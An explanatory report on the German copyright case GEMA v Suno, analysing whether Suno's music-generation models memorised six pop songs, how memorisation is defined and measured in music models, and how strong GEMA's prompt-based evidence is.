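# Memorisation of GEMA songs in Suno's music models and in their outputs

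## The dispute, the six songs and how Suno's generator works

*GEMA v Suno* is a German copyright case about an AI music generator and six well-known pop songs. The central question is whether a generative model can hold a song in its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that the parameters retain at least part of a training item's content, beyond general patterns such as which chords tend to follow which.

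The claimant, GEMA, is a collecting society. Composers, lyricists and music publishers transfer rights in their music to it, and it licenses the music and collects the fees. According to its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA represents more than 100,000 members in Germany and over two million rightholders worldwide. The defendant, Suno, is a US company that develops, runs and licenses a generator that turns a typed request into a finished recording with vocals and instruments. Suno released a beta version in July 2023, and by May 2024 more than ten million people had used the generator. The case concerns versions 3.5 and 4.

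The 42nd Civil Chamber of the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) decided largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. The chamber held that both versions contained the six songs in their parameters, that storing them there was copying, and that recordings GEMA had obtained from the generator reproduced the songs in recognisable form (LG München I, 2026). It also held that Suno had infringed US copyright by copying the songs for training. It ordered Suno to stop and to disclose its use of the songs and the revenue from it, and declared Suno liable for damages without setting a sum. It rejected one claim, which concerned the right of making works available to the public. The first-instance judgment was not final when issued, and Suno said the same day that it was considering an appeal.

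### The six works

| Work | Composers | Best-known recording |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Kristina Bach | Helene Fischer |
| "Daddy Cool" | Frank Farian | Boney M. |
| "Rasputin" | Frank Farian, Fred Jay, George Reyam | Boney M. |
| "Big in Japan" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | Alphaville |
| "Forever Young" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | Alphaville |
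| "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of…)", chorus only | David Lubega, Christian Pletschacher | Lou Bega |

The published judgment gives only initials for three of these composers; King (2026), a report in the legal trade publication JUVE Patent, gives their full names. Press accounts of the list vary. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) includes "Cheri Cheri Lady" by Modern Talking among the songs GEMA tested on the generator, but it is not one of the six in the judgment.

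David Lubega, who performs as Lou Bega, and Christian Pletschacher based their "Mambo No. 5" on an older mambo by Pérez Prado and added a sung chorus. GEMA claimed rights only in that chorus. The chamber treated the chorus as a separate work because it takes only a looped riff from Prado, of a kind that Suno's own musical expert had described as standard in Cuban piano music. Frank Mertens, the third co-author of the two Alphaville songs, had signed no agreement with GEMA about AI uses. German law allows each co-author to seek an injunction against an infringer without the others, so GEMA sought an injunction for all six works, but disclosure and damages only for the four that are not Alphaville songs.

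### Only the music was in dispute

Copyright law treats the composition, the lyrics and the recording of a pop song separately. The composition, or musical work, consists of the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement. The recording captures one particular performance, and the performers and the record producer hold their own rights in it. In "Forever Young", for instance, the composition includes a melody built on descending thirds over the chords C, G, A minor, F and G. A choir that recorded that melody with new words would still be using the composition.

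GEMA sued only over the compositions, not the lyrics, and submitted recordings of the songs merely to illustrate the music (LG München I, paras. 143–144). Suno objected that GEMA held no rights in the master recordings, but the chamber dismissed the objection as irrelevant because GEMA was not asserting any such rights (para. 234).

Because of this narrowing, the relevant evidence is the music to which the generator set the lyrics. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, so the presence of those words in an output is not evidence about the model, but the staff entered no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The narrowing also means that an output can copy the musical work even with a different singer and studio sound, and that a close imitation of a singer's voice would not have helped GEMA in this case.

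Suno trained on audio files together with descriptive data such as titles and lyrics. Sheet music does not appear in the agreed facts, so the compositions' melodies reached the model as sound in recordings.

### From the warning letter to the judgment

From September 2024, GEMA prepared the case by making supplementary agreements with composers, heirs' representatives and publishers, in which they expressly gave it the exclusive right to use the works in AI systems. Its lawyers sent Suno a warning letter, the formal demand that usually precedes a German copyright suit, on 17 January 2025, and GEMA filed the claim on 21 January. Suno later complained that the letter was too superficial for it to trace the alleged infringements in its systems.

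On 21 October 2025, GEMA extended its claim to the training itself, asking the court to prohibit Suno from copying the songs for training, which had taken place in the United States. Suno did not consent, but the chamber admitted the extension. It reasoned that one set of proceedings could then settle the whole conflict, and that much of the argument about how the model works was relevant to both the old and new claims.

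Three weeks after that extension, on 11 November 2025, the same court gave judgment in GEMA's suit against OpenAI (date from RAUE, GEMA's law firm in the Suno case). That suit was about song lyrics in the models behind ChatGPT. GEMA won and OpenAI appealed. The Suno case involved a similar question about music, where comparing an output with an original is harder than comparing two texts word for word.

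The chamber heard the parties on 9 March 2026. It questioned one witness about the authorship of "Daddy Cool" and the authority of Farian's representatives, and played all the original songs and generated recordings in evidence. Härting's *First day of hearings in the legal dispute GEMA vs Suno Inc* reported that Suno then had until 7 April to reply in writing. The chamber had planned to give judgment on 12 June but moved the date to 31 July. The full grounds run to 137 pages, according to *KI-Flash* (2026), a summary by the law firm SKW Schwarz.

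### How Suno built the model

A German civil judgment normally begins with the facts that neither side disputes and then sets out what each side claims. The chamber's account of the generator, in paragraphs 9 to 28, is in the undisputed part. It describes a system with two kinds of neural network, a transformer and a diffusion model, which the chamber together calls "the model".

Suno first assembled a collection of millions of complete recordings, stored as audio files, and their metadata (data describing each recording, such as its title, genre and lyrics). It needed complete recordings because a short clip cannot show how a piece develops over several minutes or how a genre's conventions are used across a whole song. The collection included recordings of all six works, which Suno had copied from YouTube. Suno took the metadata from freely accessible websites and joined each audio file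 with its metadata into what the judgment calls a bundle.

Suno then converted the bundles into tokens, small units made up only of numbers. It cut the audio into fragments of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and extracted certain properties of each: its loudness, timbre and brightness, the shape of its frequency spectrum, and whether it contains a voice. If each fragment yields one token, a three-minute song becomes a sequence of 3,600 to 18,000 tokens.

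This conversion deliberately discards detail. The step, called quantisation, is like rounding in that many slightly different sounds get the same numerical code. Suno argued in its defence that, because of this loss, nobody can reconstruct an exact passage of the original recording from such tokens. This argument is stronger for recordings than for compositions. GEMA's claim was about the tune, which a listener can recognise even through a bad telephone line.

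Suno then turned the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that tokens with related meanings lie close together, and used them to train the networks. The networks' parameters started at random values, and Suno's software adjusted them over many cycles and billions of calculations. In a transformer, each adjustment typically makes the network a little better at predicting the next token in the training data. Suno trained the networks on metadata and sound together, so the finished parameters link certain texts with certain sounds, which lets users generate music by typing words.

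Both sides accept that the finished model contains no audio files as such, but they disagree about whether its parameters hold the songs in some other form. Suno said the parameters hold only learned patterns and generalised features, while GEMA said they hold the songs completely and unchanged.

### From a prompt to a recording

A user enters a prompt on Suno's website. It can contain lyrics or a description of the song's content, a musical style and a title. Users can also upload sample recordings, exclude styles or choose the gender of the singing voice. GEMA used only the lyrics, style and title fields. These correspond to the kinds of metadata that Suno had attached to its training recordings. According to paragraph 15 of LG München I, the generator uses such metadata to call up the patterns and probabilities trained for it.

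The transformer works through a sequence one token at a time. Its final layer has one neuron for every token it could choose next, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, which is higher for more likely tokens. A formula called softmax converts the activations into probabilities that add up to 1. It calculates e^z for each token, where z is the token's activation and e is about 2.718, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all the tokens.

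Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, could come next, and only A would continue a familiar melody.

| Token | Activation z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

Given the same parameters, internal state and input, the transformer calculates these same three percentages every time. Chance can enter only at the next step, when the system picks a token. If the system always takes the most likely token, it will pick A on every run, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, it might pick A on the first run and B on the second. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next calculation, so two runs that pick different tokens early on may produce quite different music.

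How much they differ depends on how uneven the probabilities are. If ten steps in a row had the percentages in the table, a random draw would pick the familiar continuation all ten times in about 1.7% of runs. If A's activation rose from 2 to 6 and the others stayed the same, A's probability would rise to 99.1%, and the system would pick it ten times in a row in about 91% of runs. The parameters are fixed in both cases, so a fixed model can produce a given passage almost every time or only occasionally, and a single output isn't enough to tell which.

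Entering the same prompt again therefore generates another random output with the same odds as before. The chamber makes this point at paragraph 252, and it mattered because GEMA had entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times per song.

The diffusion model works differently, by removing noise in steps. Suno trained it on audio with artificially added noise, so that it learned to tell the signal from the noise. In use, it estimates how much of its input is noise and subtracts part of that estimate, which leaves a slightly cleaner version. It repeats this until it no longer detects a relevant level of noise. The estimate, like the transformer's percentages, is always the same for the same input. In diffusion systems generally, variation comes mainly from the random noise with which generation starts, though the chamber's account does not discuss this. The account also does not explain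 how Suno divides the work between the two networks, so it gives no basis for attributing a difference between two outputs to one network or the other.

The generator produces two recordings, or outputs, for each prompt within seconds. The user can start listening before the file is complete, and can afterwards download, publish or share it. Free accounts allow ten songs a day. Subscribers can make 500 songs a month for 10 dollars or 2,000 for 30 dollars, with permission to use them commercially. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, told DW that users worldwide make around seven million songs a day.

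Suno's website is hosted in the United States, but for users in Germany an outside provider keeps the model on edge servers there, which are placed close to users to reduce delay. If the model's parameters contain the six songs, the songs are also on servers in Germany, where German copyright law applies.

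## What memorisation means and how it is measured in music generators

Whether Suno's parameters contain the six songs depends partly on what counts as containing a song. GEMA and Suno agreed that memorisation is a state of the model and that regurgitation appears in its outputs. They disagreed about how closely an output must match a training item and what a close match proves. The chamber adopted its own definition, which is closer to GEMA's.

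### Three definitions

Under GEMA's definition, at paragraph 32 of LG München I, a model has memorised training data if its parameters hold information about specific training items in a way that means it can reproduce them, in whole or in part, in its outputs. An output is a regurgitation if it reproduces a training item explicitly or comes sufficiently close. GEMA proposed comparing the output with the training data and assuming memorisation if the output appears there.

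Suno defined memorisation as a state in which parts of a model have specialised in recognising a particular training example and have learned the matching response by heart. It added that a model can recognise an example without storing it. Suno used "regurgitation" only for an exact copy of a training item in an output, and "memorisation effects" for both exact copies and outputs that merely resemble particular training data. It argued that GEMA had shown no regurgitation and that memorisation effects do not prove memorisation in the model (para. 68). GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effects".

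The chamber distinguishes between information and content. At paragraph 243 it requires a "complete" adoption of training data in the parameters, but it uses "complete" in an unusual sense. The model must have taken over at least part of the content as well as patterns and correlations. It need not retain the whole item, or retain it exactly. On this definition a recognisable stretch of melody could be enough.

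Four invented cases bring out the differences.

| What the model does | GEMA | Suno | The chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the disco style | No memorisation | No memorisation | No memorisation |
| Outputs the tune of "Rasputin" in another key | Memorisation, shown by regurgitation | A memorisation effect, which proves nothing about the parameters | Memorisation, unless the prompt or chance explains the tune |
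| Outputs the exact recording of "Rasputin" | Memorisation, shown by regurgitation | Regurgitation | Memorisation, unless the prompt or chance explains the match |
| Holds "Rasputin" but never outputs it | Memorisation, if some input could bring the song out | Possibly memorisation | Memorisation, but comparing outputs cannot reveal it |

Nobody in the case claimed that learning a style is memorisation. Thousands of disco recordings have a steady bass drum and octave leaps in the bass, and a model can learn these features without retaining any one song.

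The changed key matters most for GEMA, because it sued only over the compositions. Moving a tune up a semitone changes the pitch of every note, but listeners still hear the same tune. Under Suno's definition, a generator could perform all of "Rasputin" a semitone higher without regurgitating anything, so the definition suits a dispute about recordings better than one about melodies.

Suno counts exact copies as memorisation effects, so if these effects prove nothing about the model's parameters, even an exact copy of a recording may prove nothing about them. This fits Suno's broader argument, at paragraph 85, that nobody can infer the contents of the parameters from the properties of individual outputs.

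GEMA's definition of memorisation covers any song the model can reproduce, even if it never does. A filter that blocks certain prompts changes what users receive but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards could therefore at most prevent regurgitation and did nothing about memorisation.

The chamber distinguishes patterns from content but sets no threshold between them. A loop of four common chords is a pattern and the full melody of "Forever Young" is content, but a two-bar riff could be either. The definition is easiest to apply to long, distinctive passages.

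### From matching words to matching tunes

The chamber starts from research on language models. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that such models can contain training text and that outsiders can extract it. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a paper on music generators, notes that language models have since output private information about individuals and entire copyrighted books. Exact copying is easy to test in text because a computer can compare an output with a training document character by character. Even so, the chamber notes, citing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) and other work, that some studies require an identical match and others accept a partial one, depending on the type of model and the purpose of the study.

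For images, the chamber relied on a document that Suno had submitted, Nicholas Carlini's *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright and generative AI* (2025). The chamber inferred from it that researchers call an image memorised when the distance between the pixels of the original and those of the output is very small, even if not every pixel matches. For example, if someone brightens every pixel by one step on a scale of 256, no pixel matches the original, but nobody looking at the picture would notice.

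Tests for memorisation in audio need still more tolerance, because quantisation removes small differences between sounds before training begins. A model trained on the resulting tokens has no information about those differences, so it could reproduce them only by luck. If memorisation required an exact copy of the sound, such a model would count as having memorised almost nothing, even if it played back every song in its training data from beginning to end.

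The chamber reached the same conclusion at paragraph 245. It called an exact match hard to imagine for such models and also unnecessary, since quantisation drops details that human senses hardly register. That description of quantisation does not hold for every audio tokeniser, because a crude one can also lose audible detail, though this matters less for a tune than for a recording.

Researchers can still look for exact matches among the tokens. *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), the study the chamber relied on for music models, describes two earlier experiments. Copet and colleagues gave MusicGen, a music model, pieces of its own training data, had it continue them for five seconds, and counted exact matches and partial matches of 80%. Epple and colleagues put imperceptible watermarks in the training data of similar models and found them again in the outputs, so some very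 fine detail can survive tokenisation even though other detail is lost.

Finding a tune that has changed key or singer requires a comparison of notes. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which concerns a system that generates notes instead of audio, gives a simple formula. It writes two melodies as strings of symbols, A and B, and defines their similarity as

Sim(A, B) = 1 − WER(A, B).

Word error rate (WER), a measure borrowed from speech recognition, is the number of symbols one would have to change, add or delete to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the reference string. If an output changes one note of a ten-note phrase and leaves out another, the error rate is 2/10 and the similarity is 0.8.

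The similarity depends on what the symbols stand for. Moving the notes C, E, G, E up a tone gives D, F sharp, A, F sharp. If the symbols are note names, all four differ and the similarity is 0. If the symbols are instead the steps between notes, counted in semitones, both melodies are +4, +3, −3 and the similarity is 1. The choice of symbols therefore determines whether a version of "Rasputin" in another key counts as a match.

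A high similarity could also mean that the tune is a cliché. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* therefore compares an output's distances to the two closest training melodies. If the output is 0.05 from one song and 0.70 from the next closest, it has probably reproduced the first. Distances of 0.30 and 0.32 suggest a formula that many songs share. The method needs the whole training collection, with versions of the same song grouped together. Otherwise, if the collection holds twenty versions of "Daddy Cool", the two melodies closest to a copy of it will probably both be "Daddy Cool", and the copy will look like a cliché.

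None of these comparisons can detect a memorised song that the model never outputs. For cases where the training data are unknown, the chamber also mentions measuring how certain a model is of what it produces. One such measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. If a model gives every token of a passage a probability of 66.5%, the perplexity is 1/0.665, or about 1.5. At 99.1% it is about 1.01. Very low perplexity on a long and unusual melody suggests that the melody was in the training data. A single held note would also score low, so the figure needs to be compared with the perplexity of similar music from outside the training set. The method also requires the model's internal probabilities, which Suno's users do not see.

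### Why repeated songs are easier to memorise

Researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is a main cause of memorisation. The chamber cites Yang and colleagues' *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2024) for this, and adds that memorisation occurs mainly in large models. That study concerned models that write software, but Suno described a similar effect in music in its brief of 13 February 2026. Suno acknowledged that training data can contain several variations of the same work, and that a model then learns a stronger association between certain metadata, such as a title or lyrics, and certain musical properties, such as key and rhythm. When a user enters the same metadata, the outputs mostly have similar properties, especially if the metadata are rare in the training data overall.

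A hit song can enter a training collection many times, as the original single, a remaster, live recordings, covers and karaoke tracks. The singers, tempos and mixes differ, so a parameter update that helps the network predict the drum sound in one version may not help with another. The melody is nearly the same throughout, so an update that helps predict it helps with all the versions. This repetition should favour memorising the composition over any single recording.

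Rare metadata matter because they can identify a particular song. Suppose that 100,000 recordings in a hypothetical collection are labelled "disco" and that 40 of them are versions of "Daddy Cool". Only 0.04% of the recordings with that label are then versions of the song. If the full lyrics of "Daddy Cool" occur only with those 40 recordings, every recording with those lyrics is a version of it. GEMA's staff entered full lyrics along with a style and a title, which is close to the most specific text a user could supply.

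Suno's account and the chamber's use different terms, but both involve a link between text and music that training has made unusually strong. Suno classed the result as similar statistics, while under the chamber's definition the link becomes memorisation once it is strong enough to carry part of the song's content. But Suno mentioned only key, rhythm and "other" properties, and did not concede that these could include melody. The agreed facts do not include the number of versions of any of the six songs, so the strength of the effect in Suno's case is unknown.

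According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), Bralios and colleagues found in 2024 that memorisation in audio diffusion models increases as the training set shrinks. Suno's millions of recordings should therefore make an average track harder to memorise, but not necessarily a song that occurs in dozens of versions, each with the same lyrics attached.

### The study the chamber relied on

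GEMA submitted the paper *Bob's Confetti* as an exhibit, and the chamber cited it as evidence that music generators can memorise songs, that Suno's model is particularly susceptible, and that researchers measure memorisation in music with similarity scores and human listeners. In the paper, Roh and colleagues gave Suno lyrics altered to sound like those of well-known songs but mean something different, then compared the music it generated with the original recordings. They do not give Suno's version number, so their results cannot be attributed to version 3.5 or version 4. The July 2025 edition lists Suno results for nine rap, pop and Christmas songs. A February 2026 revision covers eleven songs, with three variants of each.

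They used three kinds of score. For the one they call AudioJudge, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o listen to both recordings and rate the similarity of melody and rhythm from 0 to 1. CLAP converts each recording into a list of numbers that represents its overall sound and measures how close the two lists are. CoverID comes from software for recognising cover versions, and here a lower number means a closer match. These are the July 2025 results for five pop songs on Suno:

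| Song | CLAP | CoverID (lower is closer) | Melody | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "APT." (Rosé and Bruno Mars) | 0.852 | 0.119 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| "Espresso" (Sabrina Carpenter) | 0.829 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "Let It Be" (The Beatles) | 0.639 | 0.349 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "Can't Help Falling in Love" (Elvis Presley) | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "We Will Rock You" (Queen) | 0.518 | 0.423 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

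All five outputs look like near copies by melody score, but they differ sharply on the other measures. "Espresso" and Queen's "We Will Rock You" have the same melody score, but the CoverID distance for the Queen song is four times as large. Roh and colleagues describe the Queen output as closer to a new creation than to direct memorisation.

"Jingle Bell Rock" scored 0.95 for melody in every listed run, while "Jingle Bells" ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. Two runs with the same lyrics and prompt had CLAP scores of 0.701 and 0.417, so chance alone can change a score substantially.

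Roh and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare outputs with the wrong songs, to check that it was not simply rating everything highly. They report that it distinguished matched from mismatched pairs, and in the revision the matched pairs scored between 65 and 92 out of 100. This control does not separate memory of the music from the influence of the words, because lyrics that imitate the original keep its syllables and stresses, and with them some of its rhythm. Separating the two would require other music set to the same lyrics, by a composer who had never heard the song or a model that had not been trained on it. The melody scores are less affected by this problem, but rap songs such as "DNA" and "Lose Yourself" have little melody to compare.

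Human listeners judged the songs less similar than GPT-4o did. Fifteen people compared original songs with generated versions, ignoring the words, and rated the similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("almost identical"). When the generator had received the exact original lyrics, the median rating was about 3.7 for songs in Mandarin and 2.9 for songs in English. With varied or paraphrased lyrics, it fell to between 1.6 and 1.8. The chamber was right that the study combined automatic scores with human judgement, but the listeners heard only outputs from YuE, an openly available music generator, so their ratings are not direct evidence about Suno. The ratings agreed best with CoverID, which is a reason to give the weaker CoverID results in the table more weight than the uniform melody scores.

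Roh and colleagues also gave YuE the exact lyrics of sixteen songs. "Basket Case" by Green Day scored 0.95 for melody, and "Empire State of Mind" by Jay-Z scored 0.85 even when the requested style was airy, uplifting female pop. "Lose Yourself" scored only 0.40 with the same style request. The lyrics often had more influence than the style, which is relevant to GEMA's method of entering original lyrics. The team also gave altered lyrics to the video generator Veo 3, which produced a rapper in a hoodie resembling the one in the video for "Lose Yourself".

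The AudioJudge scores are unstable between the two editions. Both contain a test of "Houlai", a Mandarin ballad by Rene Liu, in which YuE received the same lyrics with different style requests. The CLAP and CoverID figures are identical in the two editions, so the recordings were presumably the same. Yet the rhythm score for one recording fell from 0.98 to 0.75 after the team rewrote its instructions to GPT-4o and asked it to rate harmony, vocal identity and overall style as well. The melody score for "Let It Be" fell from 0.90 in the first edition to 0.45 in the revision, which used several variants per song. The first edition reports that the method worked poorly on many K-pop songs, while the revision reports consistently high scores for K-pop.

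The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small and that their results hold only for the time of testing, because commercial generators change. How closely the altered lyrics imitated the sound of the originals did not reliably predict the scores (correlations of 0.24 to 0.40, none statistically significant). The researchers also had no access to the training data, and they name work with such data as a future task. The chamber was better placed in this respect because Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs.

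The study's figures do not show that Suno's model is particularly susceptible, although the chamber cited it for that claim. The July 2025 edition lists altered-lyrics results for both Suno and YuE on only one song, "Let It Be", where YuE scored slightly higher than Suno for melody, rhythm and CLAP but much worse on CoverID. The study does support the more general claim that a commercial music generator can come very close to the melody of a famous song when it receives text resembling the lyrics. That was enough for the chamber to reject the idea that memorisation happens only in language models.

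### Studies that found little memorisation

*YuE* (2025) reports a far more reassuring result from a test that YuE's developers ran themselves. They took 1,200 items from the training data and had YuE generate a counterpart to each, using the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio as a starting point, because this mode is more prone to memorisation than others. Following earlier tests, including one on Google's MusicLM in 2023, they then compared the two sets with software that recognises cover versions. The highest similarities were well below those in a collection of real covers, and moderate even compared with those in a collection of songs grouped by genre. The developers concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns and does not reproduce entire training samples.

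The design could easily miss a small number of copies. The developers looked at the top 1% of similarity scores. If they compared every training item with every output, as their description suggests, there were 1.44 million pairs, with 14,400 in the top 1%. Only 1,200 of all the pairs could match an output with its own source. Even if 50 outputs had been faithful copies, they would have made up about 0.35% of the scores examined.

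*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) used a method better suited to finding individual copies. It studied a music generator that records which rightholders to credit for each output. The researchers searched the training set for the closest matches to each generated stem (a single layer of the music, such as the drums or bass) and had listeners judge them. They counted a stem as memorised if it reproduced the recording or the composition of a training stem that the generator had not received as input. This definition follows copyright law's distinction between recordings and compositions. Some stems were generated under the exact conditions used to train the model on a track, which is the setting most likely to bring out memorised material.

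The test counted a reproduction only if the recording's rightholders were missing from the record. It revealed one such reproduction, and none in the part that used tracks from outside the training set. Because copies were not counted when the record already named the rightholders, this is not a total for memorisation in that model.

These low figures are compatible with Roh and colleagues' findings because the tests sampled different songs. YuE's developers tested a large set of training items, while Roh and colleagues picked songs that nearly everyone knows, and GEMA also picked hits. A low average would therefore be weak evidence that Suno's model had not retained "Daddy Cool". High scores for famous songs also do not show that the model retained the millions of other songs.

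*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that few developers of music systems publish measurements of memorisation, and names YuE as an exception among major releases. The tutorial also reports that comparing mel spectrograms, which chart the strength of different frequencies over time, detects memorisation in audio diffusion models more reliably than searching with the kind of numerical summaries that CLAP produces. Experiments so far compare what goes into a music model with what comes out, and *Ghost in the Encoder* states that nobody has yet dissected the mechanisms inside a model that replicates a song.

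Some researchers are trying to reduce copying. One early proposal was to blend tracks with their beats aligned, so that the model is trained on fewer songs in their original form. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers the model away from memorised content during generation. The method reduced replication in an open text-to-audio model, but it leaves the parameters unchanged, so a generator that used it could still contain a memorised song that never appears in its outputs.

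## The evidence GEMA presented

GEMA could not inspect Suno's model, so it tested the generator as any registered user could. Its staff and lawyers entered prompts on Suno's website and chose one of the resulting recordings for each song to submit to the court. Suno accepted that its generator had produced all six recordings, but the parties disagreed about what the recordings prove.

### The prompts

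Each prompt consisted of the song's original lyrics, a musical style and the title. According to paragraph 26 of LG München I, GEMA used versions 3.5 and 4 and gave no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. For each song, the team entered the same prompt several times.

| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Recordings, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
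| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 338 | 676 |

The last column is a maximum because the generator makes two recordings per prompt, but the chamber does not say how many of them GEMA received or kept.

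The styles GEMA entered match the original songs. Schlager, for instance, is the catchy German-language pop to which "Atemlos" belongs. A disco beat in the "Rasputin" output or a synthesiser sound in the "Forever Young" output is therefore weak evidence that the model had retained either song, because GEMA asked for those styles. The melodies are stronger evidence because GEMA did not enter them. The two Alphaville songs also provide a small control. GEMA used the same style for both, so the style cannot explain why one output has the tune of "Forever Young" and the other the tune of "Big in Japan". The difference must come from the lyrics and title, from what the model had learned to associate with them, or from chance.

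Suno told the court that GEMA had entered thousands of complex prompts over several months. The chamber called this description simply wrong (para. 251). An analysis in the court file lists 3,779 GEMA prompts, but only 338 of them, about 9%, concerned the six songs. The chamber treated the rest as irrelevant and rejected Suno's argument that the prompts had provoked the results.

### One recording for each song

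GEMA said that for each of the six songs it had chosen the output that showed the infringement most strikingly, and that its other prompts for these songs had also produced infringing outputs (para. 35). Suno disputed this in detail, but GEMA still did not file the other outputs. This contributed to the failure of its claim about making the works available to the public. GEMA also filed outputs that it said infringed other songs, but these cannot show how often the generator reproduced the six.

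Suno may have been able to fill the gap itself, since it told the court that it stores users' finished recordings permanently on servers in the United States. If most of GEMA's outputs sounded nothing like the originals, those recordings would have been useful evidence for Suno, provided they still existed. The chamber does not mention that Suno submitted any. This is only weak evidence in GEMA's favour, because GEMA had the burden of proof.

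The prompt counts are the total GEMA entered for each song and do not show how many it needed to get a copy. GEMA entered 176 prompts for "Atemlos", but the recording it filed could have come from any of them, and the team could have continued after an early success to look for a clearer example. The chamber twice considers what would follow if a match took up to 176 prompts, but only for the sake of argument (paras. 316 and 394). The counts also do not show how firmly the model retained each song, so the lower count of four for "Mambo No. 5" does not mean that the model retained it more firmly than "Atemlos".

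GEMA filed one recording per song. Each came from either version 3.5 or version 4 of the generator, and the chamber's statement of facts does not say which. For each song, at least one version therefore has no filed recording, yet the chamber held that both versions contain all six songs. This conclusion may still be right, since Suno trained both versions on the songs. But the chamber discusses memorisation in "the model" as a whole and does not explain why evidence from one version also applies to the other.

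### How often the generator reproduced the songs

The more recordings GEMA had to choose from, the less a single striking one reveals about the typical output. If p is the share of outputs that are recognisable copies and n is the number of recordings, the chance of getting at least one copy is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This treats each recording as an independent draw with the same odds. The table shows the result for three invented values of p.

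| Song | Recordings | Chance if 1% are copies | Chance if 5% are copies | Chance if 10% are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 352 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| "Big in Japan" | 248 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 28 | 25% | 76% | 95% |
| "Forever Young" | 24 | 21% | 71% | 92% |
| "Rasputin" | 16 | 15% | 56% | 81% |
| "Mambo No. 5" | 8 | 8% | 34% | 57% |
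| All six songs | 676 | 0.05% | 10% | 40% |

If only 1% of outputs copied the song, GEMA would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one copy of "Atemlos" and an 8% chance for "Mambo No. 5". The two recordings from one prompt might resemble each other, however, and if each pair counted as one attempt, the chances would fall to 83% for "Atemlos" and 4% for "Mambo No. 5".

The bottom row is more favourable to GEMA. If only 1% of the outputs for each song were copies, the chance of finding at least one copy of each of the six songs would be about 1 in 1,900. The chamber found all six recognisable in the recordings. If it was right, the rate was probably well above 1% for at least some of the four songs with few prompts.

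That conclusion assumes that GEMA chose the six songs before testing them. It may have chosen them afterwards, because it had also tried other songs. If it had entered four prompts for each of 100 songs, and 1% of the outputs were copies, it could have expected at least one copy each of about eight songs, and could then have sued over those eight. The chamber does not say how GEMA chose the six.

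The filed recordings therefore establish only a minimum for how often the generator copied the songs. At least one of up to 352 outputs for "Atemlos" was a recognisable copy (about 0.3%), as was at least one of up to eight for "Mambo No. 5" (12.5%). Every other output could also have been a copy, so the recordings neither prove nor refute GEMA's claim that the generator reproduced the songs consistently. Even a low frequency would be compatible with memorisation.

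To measure how often Suno's outputs recognisably resemble a song, GEMA would have had to fix the number of prompts in advance, keep every recording and have listeners judge them all. If listeners recognised the song in 30 of 100 recordings, for example, the true rate would probably lie between about 22% and 40%. Running the same test on songs outside the training data would have shown how often listeners hear a resemblance when the model cannot have retained the song.

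An outsider probably cannot repeat GEMA's test on Suno's website today. Suno told the court it has installed filters that reliably block the exact lyrics of protected songs. GEMA said these filters did not exist when it sued in January 2025, and pointed to a Reddit post from February 2025 whose author was surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics.

### The other exhibits

In German civil cases, the claimant's exhibits usually have numbers beginning with K and the defendant's have numbers beginning with B. These are the main exhibits on memorisation and copying:

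| Exhibit | Content |
|---|---|
| K 1 | Recordings of the six original songs |
| K 2 | Transcripts of GEMA's prompts |
| K 3 | The six outputs GEMA selected |
| K 25, K 56, K 57, K 67, K 68 | GEMA's reports on the music |
| K 33, K 35.1 to K 35.5, K 52 | Research papers on memorisation |
| K 37, K 38 | Outputs relating to other songs |
| B 4 | Analysis of GEMA's prompts |
| B 33 | Nicholas Carlini's article on memorisation and copyright |
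| B 40A | Suno's technical report |
| B 57, B 61 | Suno's transcription of the music and its expert's report |

Some of the most useful evidence came from Suno itself. It did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs, and told the court that it had obtained the data from YouTube between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. According to GEMA, Suno had already admitted before the lawsuit that it had trained on these songs. Henneberg (2026), in *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)*, a lawyer's blog post, adds that GEMA also relied on Suno's statement in US proceedings that its training data included tens of millions of publicly available recordings. That general statement would have made it likely that world-famous songs were among them, but Suno's admission about the six songs removed the doubt. Without that admission, GEMA would have had to use the outputs to prove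 both that Suno had trained on the songs and that the model had retained them.

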